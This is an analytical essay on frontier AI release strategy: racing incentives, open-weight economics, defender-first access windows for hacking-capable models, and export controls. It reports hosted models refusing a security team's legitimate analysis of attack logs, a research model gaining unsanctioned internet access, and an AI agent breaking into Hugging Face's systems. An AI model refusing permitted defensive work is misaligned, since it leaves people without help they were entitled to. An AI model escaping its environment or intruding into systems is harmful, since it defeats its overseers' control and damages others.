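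The unilateralist's curse comes from mistakes about whether a release is harmful, whereas in the race every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each cuts its safety to 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time and expect 0.5, but each could do better by cutting its safety slightly while the other did not.

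The remedies therefore differ too. Averaging estimates or imagining a vote corrects an optimist's mistake, but a racing team already judges the danger correctly. Sharing information about capabilities among racing teams can raise the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims to reduce enmity or the number of competing teams.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) expected companies to be more likely to keep such agreements when they trust each other, share the gains, and would all suffer if cooperation failed. It also helps if a company loses little when a rival breaks the agreement and would gain little by breaking it first. The last two conditions are hard to meet if customers quickly move to whoever has the best model.

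### Why a developer behind the frontier gains from publishing

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models why a developer in a race would publish its work. It assumes that developers care only about how far ahead of or behind their best rival they are. Publishing brings a developer outside improvements, a better reputation and easier recruitment, but rivals can also learn from what it publishes. The developer gains if publishing advances its own work more than that of whichever rival ends up in front.

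Suppose three developers have positions of 100, 90 and 70, and publishing moves the publisher forward by 5. The leader has little to learn from the third developer's release and moves forward by only 2, so the third developer publishes and cuts its deficit from 30 to 27. The leader does not publish, because its release might move the second developer forward by 12 and cut the lead from 10 to 3.

The model leaves out harm to the public. Mladenovic and colleagues define a good outcome as the one with the most scientific progress, so their model can explain why a developer would release an AI system, but not whether it should. They also assume that developers know how much everyone will gain, which is doubtful for a system that nobody outside the company has used.

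*Open Sourcing GPTs*, an economic analysis from 2025, similarly concludes that a company profits more from staying closed the further it is ahead of the best open alternative. A company with a large lead may even want to make the open ecosystem less efficient. Commey adds that open release can undercut a competitor's product or make the publisher's technology a standard, while other people are harmed by misuse. But a company that profits from restricted access can also withhold too much, because it does not consider what outside defenders lose.

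### DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and Meta's change of position

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek announced R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and released its weights the same day, along with six smaller versions. The licence allows almost any use. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had offered only as a hosted model since the previous September. Commey observes that R1 put capable reasoning models beyond the control of any one American laboratory and so shortened any advantage a laboratory could gain by withholding its own models.

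Eleven days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that a new policy was not the top priority. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss. Altman said he wanted people to build on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values, a reason that makes most sense if the alternative is open AI from China.

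OpenAI also lost little by releasing gpt-oss. The larger version runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model that it kept on its own servers. A leading developer can publish a weaker model without giving up its lead, as the model of Mladenovic and colleagues would also predict. Competition led OpenAI to publish gpt-oss, but the company still tested it unusually hard first.

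Meta, by contrast, became more cautious about open releases. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg described open-source AI as "the path forward". Commey reports that Meta said developers could run its Llama 3.1 405B model on their own machines for about half the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-4o. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Zuckerberg may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have had a competitive reason. Meta was then spending heavily to build a leading laboratory, and a company that expects to lead has more to lose by publishing. Either reason would result in the same policy, so the policy is poor evidence for one over the other.

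### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, offered hosted access immediately and promised to release the weights by 27 July, a date it set before the public had used the model. In its launch post on the Kimi website, Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It said it was using the time before the weights' release to settle technical details with hosting companies and the maintainers of open-source software. The eleven days therefore served mainly to make the release run smoothly.

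Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights as promised (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). It also published a technical report on its training methods and some of the software it had used for training. In a statement reprinted by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, *Kimi K3开放日*), Moonshot said that its new methods got about 2.5 times as much intelligence from the same computing power, and that it hoped the software would help readers train their own next models. In a race, giving rivals training methods and software as well as a finished model makes sense only for a developer that expects to gain more from outsiders than the leaders gain from it.

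Few people could run K3 themselves. Moonshot recommended at least 64 linked AI processors, which would cost $1.6 million at $25,000 each. Hosting companies, governments and large criminal groups could afford them.

The British and American institutes' test, in which K3 finished one of ten simulated attacks, gives some idea of the capability such a group would get. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3% and 45%. If it is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding within seven tries, though real networks have defenders who might notice the failed attempts before then.

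### How far open models trail in hacking

Frontier lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs comparably. Commey reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months in tests between January and September 2025. If a closed developer withholds a hacking ability that its model already has, the lag roughly indicates how soon the public will be able to download a model with a similar ability.

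The institute also estimated the cost of a long simulated attack, in which a model reads and writes 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Anthropic's. Repeated attempts may make up for some difference in skill, but not if the attack requires a step that the cheaper model can never do.

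The evidence for a shrinking lag has several weaknesses. The institute did not publish model-by-model results for 2025, so outsiders cannot check the earlier range. The tests of long attacks used only a few simulated networks, and the institute considers them weaker evidence than its 70 short tasks. The cost figures leave out staff and access to a target. Commey also warns that an attacker may take longer to put a model to use than the lag between release dates suggests, or less time if the attacker steals a closed model.

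*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) also found a shrinking lag, using a scale of general ability built from many tests. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 units. The frontier advanced by about 1.03 units a year, so the lag fell from about nine months to four and a half. Because the scale measures general ability, this result does not confirm the institute's figures for hacking, but the two different methods show the lag falling by a similar amount.

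### What a delay costs a closed developer

Zhang and colleagues also measured how quickly a model loses customers, using weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one line of text. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. Large companies with long contracts switch more slowly, so these figures describe the most competitive part of the market.

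The same data show how publishing weights reduces a developer's revenue. Other companies can host an open-weight model, and the cheapest of them typically charged about a quarter of the developer's own price. Most of the revenue from open-weight models on OpenRouter went to these outside hosts. Moonshot kept K3 to itself for only eleven of the twelve weeks' worth of days in which a model usually earns the most, which suggests that it cared more about spreading the model than about hosting revenue. It was also short of computing capacity, so it could not have served all the demand.

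Zhang and colleagues then modelled a race between two closed developers. Each month, each developer either pays to release a new model or keeps its aging one. A developer slightly ahead of equal rivals would increase its market share from 27% to 46%, and one slightly behind would drop to 14%, so each prefers moving ahead of its rival to matching it. If a release costs between 0.4% and 0.8% of annual market revenue, each developer releases four to six times a year, usually a month or two after its rival. On OpenRouter, the leading seller, Anthropic, typically released a frontier model one week after a rival did.

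They conclude that competition leads to fewer releases than would be best for society, because customers gain more from a better model than the developer can charge for. By one of their estimates, a small improvement is worth 17% more to society than to the developer. The calculation leaves out harm to people who are not customers, so it conflicts less with the race to the precipice than it seems to. If that harm exceeded 17% of the developer's gain from each improvement, the conclusion would reverse. The two models differ mainly in their assumptions about how dangerous a new release is, and neither measures that danger.

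Open models have two opposite effects on this race. Participants in a forum discussion, *how do open ai models affect incentive to race*, suggest that good open models reduce the profit from being ahead, and so the incentive to race, but may leave closed developers wanting to stay just ahead of them. Zhang and colleagues' estimates support the second effect: even if every closed developer stopped improving, each would lose about 41% of its share in a year to open and other alternatives. The narrower gap raises that to about 66%. A closed developer therefore earns less from each model and needs a new one sooner.

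In theory, complete openness would end the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers laboratories that publish every finding immediately. Each has the same chance of winning whatever it contributes, so it gains nothing by hurrying, and it takes full account of the danger its research adds. In an example with three laboratories, full sharing can reduce research to the amount they would choose together, whereas removing only the competition to win leaves it more than five times higher. But any laboratory that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. Moonshot falls far short of complete openness because it publishes finished weights but works privately on its next model.

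### Clauses that let a laboratory follow its rivals

Some safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards after a rival's careless release. Such a clause reduces what a careful company loses when others are careless, one of the conditions that Askell and colleagues thought would help cooperation. A company may also promise stricter safeguards if it knows it can abandon them in an emergency.

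If two laboratories have such a clause and each waits for the other to move first, neither relaxes its safeguards. The arrangement fails when a third developer publishes a comparable model as open weights. Anyone can remove the safeguards from that model, so both laboratories can argue that their condition has been met. The most tolerant developer has then influenced the two laboratories' decisions as well as its own.

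Companies can also misjudge their rivals. Suppose each rival has a 5% chance each year of appearing, rightly or wrongly, to have released something dangerous. The chance that the clause applies that year is then 5% with one rival and 40% with ten independent rivals. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a leading model faced a comparable new rival more than once every two weeks. A clause is safer if the company must prove that its own change adds little risk and must restore the safeguards when the rival withdraws or fixes its model, though a company cannot restore safeguards on a model it has already published.

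### The pauses of 2026

Some people in the industry wanted to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the frontier", which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites. Employees cannot commit their companies to anything, but a joint statement may help convince a company that its rivals' staff would also support restraint.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI had good reason to pause regardless of what its rivals did, since an escaped model could have damaged the company. The pause shows that a company under competitive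 pressure can suspend this work for eleven days to fix its own problem, which is much easier than giving up an advantage for the public's benefit.

Anthropic went further, though no incident had forced it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

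If the delay carries through to the next launch, it could cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. At the usual rate of decline on OpenRouter, its current model would lose about a third of its remaining share of revenue in six more weeks. Anthropic can probably afford this better than most developers, since it earned the most revenue there in 106 of 116 weeks.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue. If Amodei's aim were only to give society more time, the delay would achieve very little.

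But Amodei's stated aim was to make Anthropic's own models safer, which a count of days does not measure. In a race, those precautions matter if Anthropic wins. Suppose it has a one-in-three chance of being first to a dangerous capability, and the risk of disaster is 10% if Anthropic is first and 15% if a rival is. If six weeks of work reduces Anthropic's risk to 8%, the delay lowers the overall risk unless it also cuts Anthropic's chance of being first by more than about 9.5 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but the two sides would need to settle how much safer six weeks of work can make the models and how much of a lead Anthropic loses by waiting.

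Restraint by several leading companies would delay dangerous capabilities more than restraint by one, and it would also benefit those companies commercially. In the release game of Zhang and colleagues, two developers that maximise their joint profit release less often than competing developers do, even though the model does not include danger. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to tell a safety agreement from a cartel unless the companies showed what they had done with the extra time.

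An agreement among American companies would also leave out Moonshot and DeepSeek. Their models might improve more slowly with fewer American advances to learn from, but they would not stop improving. At the lag the UK AI Security Institute measured, open models would match the leading models' present hacking abilities in four to seven months, whether or not the leading models had improved by then.

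## 2026: giving defenders a powerful model before the public

A developer that withholds a model with dangerous hacking skills gains a few months before the public can download something similar. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use those months by giving its strongest model to organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems first. This created a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public, and so before most attackers. OpenAI's partners also had early access to GPT-2, but used it to study the model rather than to fix anything.

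### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking came from its skill at programming and reasoning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to take complete control of a machine.

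Anthropic let eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use the model, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million of free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners had only hosted access, so they could not leak the weights the way someone had leaked LLaMA's.

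Anthropic said it was hurrying because other developers, some less careful, would soon have similar models. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that many companies would have such a model within 6 to 12 months and might release it without safeguards. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, so its 200 or so partners were a tiny fraction of those at risk.

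Anthropic set no end date for the restriction. It did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to offer models of the same class once it had good enough safeguards. On 2 June, it wrote that it had not yet built such safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and described its safeguards as robust enough for general use. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but outsiders could not easily tell what had changed since then.

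Separate AI systems called classifiers check what people ask Fable 5. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around the safeguards, and found none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. The Glasswing partners received the same model, named Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

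The June release therefore gave the public most of the model's abilities but not its hacking skills. Anthropic could withhold those as long as the classifiers worked and no other developer offered the same skills.

### The 90-day embargo

The custom in computer security is to warn a program's maker before publishing a flaw in it. OpenAI invoked this custom for GPT-2, and it gives defenders a similar head start on individual flaws. The usual delay is 90 days, with a possible extension of 30. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) credits the standard theory of this practice to a 2008 paper by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu. In that theory, a coordinator decides when to publish the flaw and the maker decides when to release a patch. The best deadline gives the maker enough time to write the patch but not enough to put it off.

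An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a program has a secret flaw that some attackers find anyway, costing users $400,000 a month until the maker patches it. The maker compensates users for a tenth of their losses. It can patch the flaw quickly at high cost or slowly at low cost.

| Patch ready after | Cost of making it | Users' losses | Total cost to society | Cost to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
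| 1 month | $3.0m | $0.4m | $3.4m | $3.04m |
| 3 months | $0.5m | $1.2m | $1.7m | $0.62m |
| 9 months | $0.2m | $3.6m | $3.8m | $0.56m |

Without a deadline, the maker takes nine months, although three would be best for society. Suppose publishing an unpatched flaw multiplies the monthly losses by ten. With a three-month deadline, taking nine months would cost the maker $2.7 million, so it patches in three. A one-month deadline would do harm, because the maker would still take three months, which costs it less than rushing, and its users would lose $8.4 million.

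According to Landolt and colleagues, an embargo protects people under three conditions: attackers do not already know the flaw, the maker can patch it before attackers discover it, and attackers need some time to work out an attack from the patch. AI makes all three less likely to hold. Many people with capable models can find the same flaw cheaply, and turning a patch into an attack now takes hours instead of days or weeks. A patch also protects only the users who install it, and it shows attackers how to harm the rest. If a model can quickly find any flaw that researchers are keeping secret, defenders gain more from having the model early than from early notice of each flaw.

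### A race between patches and attacks

Landolt and colleagues turn this idea into a game with three players. An AI developer decides how many weeks to give a new model to a defender alone. The defender and an attacker then work on the same flaws for up to 48 weeks, each attempting one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit (a working method of attack). The attacker can then strike every week, but does less damage as more users install the patch. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to build an exploit.

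Each step's weekly chance of success depends on the AI model used. For example, an attacker has a 14% chance per week of writing a working exploit with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, and a 26% chance with Mythos Preview. A step with weekly probability p takes 1/p weeks on average, so the paper's probabilities give the following times for a single flaw, ignoring attacks based on the patch.

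| Models in use | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, the defender saves three weeks and the attacker saves more than four and a half, so the attacker's lead doubles. When only the defender gets it, the defender usually finishes first. Users still need nine weeks to install the patch, because a better model does not make them update sooner.

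The full game has the same pattern. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's overall result hardly changes. Withholding Mythos Preview from both sides would not help the defender overtake the attacker either. Giving the defender a 24-week head start cuts attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Keeping the attacker a generation behind for the whole game would lower it only slightly more, to 0.26, and each extra week of delay leaves the developer worse off. The best window in this calculation is therefore 24 weeks, or 168 days.

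That figure depends heavily on how Landolt and colleagues built the game. They could not measure the loss from a week's delay, so they tried a range of values and reported the result for one of them. They also assumed two flaws. With one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks, close to the customary 90 days. They never modeled more than three because the calculations become too large, though a real defender may face thousands. Their finding that some head start beats none is more robust. It held in 80% to 95% of random variations, depending on which new model they considered.

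Even this range is probably too narrow, because the weekly probabilities all came from one language model. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five security experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each "expert" read test results and developers' reports, then estimated how often each step would succeed. The random variations reflect how much the five sets of estimates differed, but estimates from the same model are likely to share many errors.

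The panel may have been too optimistic about patches. It gave Mythos Preview a 31% chance per week of writing one, higher than its chance of writing an exploit. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two slightly weaker models to patch six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom repaired a flaw completely. They often closed only some routes to an attack or changed how the program behaved. If Mythos Preview wrote patches half as often as the panel estimated, the defender would need 13.4 weeks on average, and an attacker with Opus 4.6 would be ahead again.

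Landolt and colleagues also assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the early-access window closes, meaning that no rival publishes a comparable model and nobody steals one.

### If attackers find another source

Commey drops this assumption. As in the GPT-2 example, attackers find a substitute at an average rate of λ per year. Selected defenders finish protecting themselves at an average rate of μ per year, and the window lasts τ years. A head start helps only if the defenders finish before the attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. The probability of this is

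P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that the defenders finish before the attackers if the window never closes. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side has finished by time τ.

In Commey's main example, μ is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average, and λ is 0.95, so attackers need a little over a year. A one-year window then has a 70% chance of working, from 2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45)). The middle of the UK AI Security Institute's latest range for the frontier lag in hacking is 5.5 months. If attackers need only that long on average, λ is about 2.18 and the probability falls to 53%.

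| Length of window | Substitute takes 12.6 months on average | Substitute takes 5.5 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 33% | 30% |
| 168 days | 58% | 47% |
| 1 year | 70% | 53% |
| No end date | 72% | 53% |

The first row is the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Lengthening a short window helps a lot, but extending it beyond a year adds almost nothing, because one side has usually finished by then. Only faster defenders can then raise the odds. To bring the odds back to 70% when substitutes take 5.5 months, defenders would have to finish in about ten weeks on average instead of five months.

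The number of rival developers also matters, because each independent source adds to the rate at which attackers can obtain a substitute. Suppose each rival publishes a comparable model on average once every two years. For Commey's defenders with a one-year window, the chance of success is 79% with one rival, 55% with four and 38% with eight. A developer can choose when to release its own model, but the head start ends when the capable rival most willing to publish does so, and no agreement between the developer and its partners can prevent that.

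Landolt and colleagues note that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network intrusions from start to finish. In the summer of 2026, 111 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. K3 succeeded in one of ten simulated attacks, so it was at best a partial substitute for Mythos Preview. But if Anthropic had planned a 168-day window for defenders, K3 would have arrived eight weeks before it ended.

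Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that advances in open-weight models made restricted access pointless. That conclusion goes too far if defenders can fix the most dangerous flaws in their systems in a few months. The argument is much stronger against keeping the model restricted for years while many defenders still have nothing comparable.

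### Comparing the window with other policies

A high chance of a successful head start does not make a defender-first window the best choice, since people also lose the benefits of open release while they wait. Commey therefore compared four policies:

- controlled access, where the model stays on the developer's servers or behind some other gate;
- a defender-first window, after which the developer publishes the weights with safeguards;
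- immediate open weights with safeguards, which skilled users can remove;
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions.

Anthropic's approach is closest to controlled access, because the company has not promised to eventually publish the model's weights. Commey scored each policy on 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including how fast attackers find substitutes, how much amateurs misuse open models and how much open release helps. The table shows how often each policy scored best under the main input ranges and under wider ones.

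| Policy | Best with main ranges | Best with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are the share of combinations of values in which each policy is best, not the probability that the policy is right. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument instead of estimating them from data. Controlled access is best in 32.3% of cases with the wider ranges, but in only 7.7% with narrower ones. In nearly a fifth of the cases where the defender-first window is best, its lead is so small that the result is practically a tie.

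The ranking changes with the amount of amateur misuse and the benefits of openness. Within the main ranges, controlled access is best in 2.5% of cases when amateur misuse is in its lowest quarter and in 38.2% when it is in its highest. Most of the cases where controlled access is best disappear as the benefits of openness grow. Two people who agree about how quickly attackers find substitutes can therefore still disagree about release, because they may expect different amounts of amateur misuse or value openness differently, and nobody has good measurements of either.

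Commey's window also depends on the selected defenders keeping the model to themselves and making repairs that work. It can replace wider access only if those defenders protect a large enough part of the software at risk. Commey suggests tying the window's length to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date. This would stop a developer from claiming to have given defenders a head start when they had fixed little. But a developer that waits for every partner to finish could wait a long time, and a rival can still publish first.

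### How many flaws defenders fixed

The best evidence that a head start helps defenders comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public had access to the model, about ten times as many as it found with Opus 4.6. Mozilla controls Firefox's code and can send updates straight to its users, so it could protect them unusually quickly after finding a flaw.

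Other large companies also sped up their patching. Anthropic wrote in a progress report that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. More patches probably mean safer software, but the number of patches doesn't measure how many attacks they prevented.

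Open-source software, which often depends on a few volunteers, had much less success. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in this software. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analyzed the ledger, as reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them individually.

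| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to the maintainers | 193 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported findings, excluding duplicates and withdrawn ones. Many of the reports were recent, which partly explains the low figure. But the share was only 8% in early September, when the list was much shorter, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 15 more fixes over the next two months.

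Anthropic also struggled to check what its models found. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October the company had more than 29,000 possible flaws, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. The company then offered maintainers a free scanner so they could check findings themselves. Poireault reports that it also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones, and each false alarm took time he could have spent on a real repair.

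The ledger probably understates what Glasswing achieved. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck, which sells information about security flaws, found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Attackers had used only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very dangerous, but attackers would also have used few of them if defenders had patched them in time.

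VulnCheck thinks the duplicates are increasing because other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are still unaddressed. If so, attackers can find them too, and the condition that made the 90-day embargo work is failing. But some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic recorded twice.

The bottleneck seems to be checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them. This matches a test by Landolt and colleagues, in which the speed of writing and testing patches affected the outcome more than anything else the AI models could do. Money for people who maintain software might extend defenders' head start more than a stronger model would. Anthropic donated $4 million, far less than the $100 million it promised in usage.

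### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Giving defenders a head start also requires a model that can do something attackers' existing tools cannot. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen public tests, most of which measure how well models write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both scored near the maximum.

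Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with an equal budget. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview at first found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clearest advantages were usually raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

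Attackers need a working exploit, but defenders can often repair a flaw without one. If Mythos Preview improved mainly at writing exploits, restricting it kept a real advantage from attackers, but defenders could have begun much of their work earlier with older models. Some of what Glasswing achieved may therefore have come from money, publicity and a sense of urgency. This suggests that a developer can help defenders before it has a model dangerous enough to withhold, though it doesn't make the restriction a mistake.

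### When hosted models refused to help

Hosted models can refuse to help defenders during an attack. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. As Commey recounts, the company's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with leading hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands and exploits. The staff then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own machines. This also kept the stolen passwords and other evidence away from outside companies.

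The episode illustrates a benefit of open weights that is hard to provide when only selected partners get access. An organisation under attack may not be one of those partners and cannot wait days for approval, but it can use a model on its own machines without a developer's permission. However, Hugging Face did not name the hosted models, and nobody tested how often they would refuse similar requests or how much longer the analysis would have taken without GLM 5.2. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, though it recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a self-run model ready as a backup.

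Commey suggests that developers could instead offer an emergency mode for identified security teams, with a separate workspace, a complete record of use and a review afterwards. The developer would keep control, but attackers would try to steal the login details, and a team would still have to show its evidence to another company. A vetted team could also keep a strong model on its own machines without anyone publishing the weights.

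Restricting public access would not have prevented this attack. OpenAI traced it mainly to an internal research model that the public had never been able to use and that the company was testing with reduced safeguards.

### Whether a head start would work in biology

Software companies can send out a finished patch automatically, but a new vaccine needs laboratory work, trials, factories and people willing to take it. Commey's example of slow defence fits this case, though it does not mention biology. If defenders need two years on average and attackers find a substitute in three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and removing the end date barely helps.

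Three months may be too short for biology. If attackers need a little over a year, as in Commey's main example, a one-year window succeeds 26% of the time and an unlimited one 34%. If attackers need ten years, an unlimited window succeeds 83% of the time, but a one-year window succeeds only 38% of the time because defenders have too little time. A biological head start would therefore have to last for years, and every capable developer would have to hold back throughout. Attackers also need laboratory skills and materials, which gives defenders more time, but a model that teaches those skills would reduce that extra time.

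Anthropic took a different approach to biology in June. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and the company planned to give a small number of researchers access without those safeguards. It wanted them to develop treatments faster, and did not present their work as preparation for giving everyone the same access. As a result, many harmless projects have to use a weaker model. Anthropic gave the example of designing the shells of viruses that carry gene therapies. Mythos-class models did this better than specialised ones, but the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

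Some biological defences, like software, can be updated quickly. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. With early access to a model, they could look for dangerous orders that the checks would miss, then update the checks in days. A short head start might help defences like these, though it would be far too short to develop a vaccine.

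## 2026: governments and companies dispute who may decide

Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and offered its twin, Mythos 5, to selected defenders. Three days later, the US Commerce Department in effect overruled that release decision by ordering the company to get a licence before letting any foreigner use either model. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train one.

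### The order that switched off Claude Fable 5

The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). As a result, defenders also lost access to Mythos 5.

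The government was reportedly worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. The department did not publish the order, so lawyers at first had to guess its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends chip companies such "is-informed" letters, but they usually concern particular buyers, and no previously known letter had covered all foreigners.

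HEAL Security identifies two other provisions in the letter. One, from the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, from the export regulations, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will end up in military-intelligence use.

Probably neither provision covers people who type questions into a website, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented because it extends laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it.

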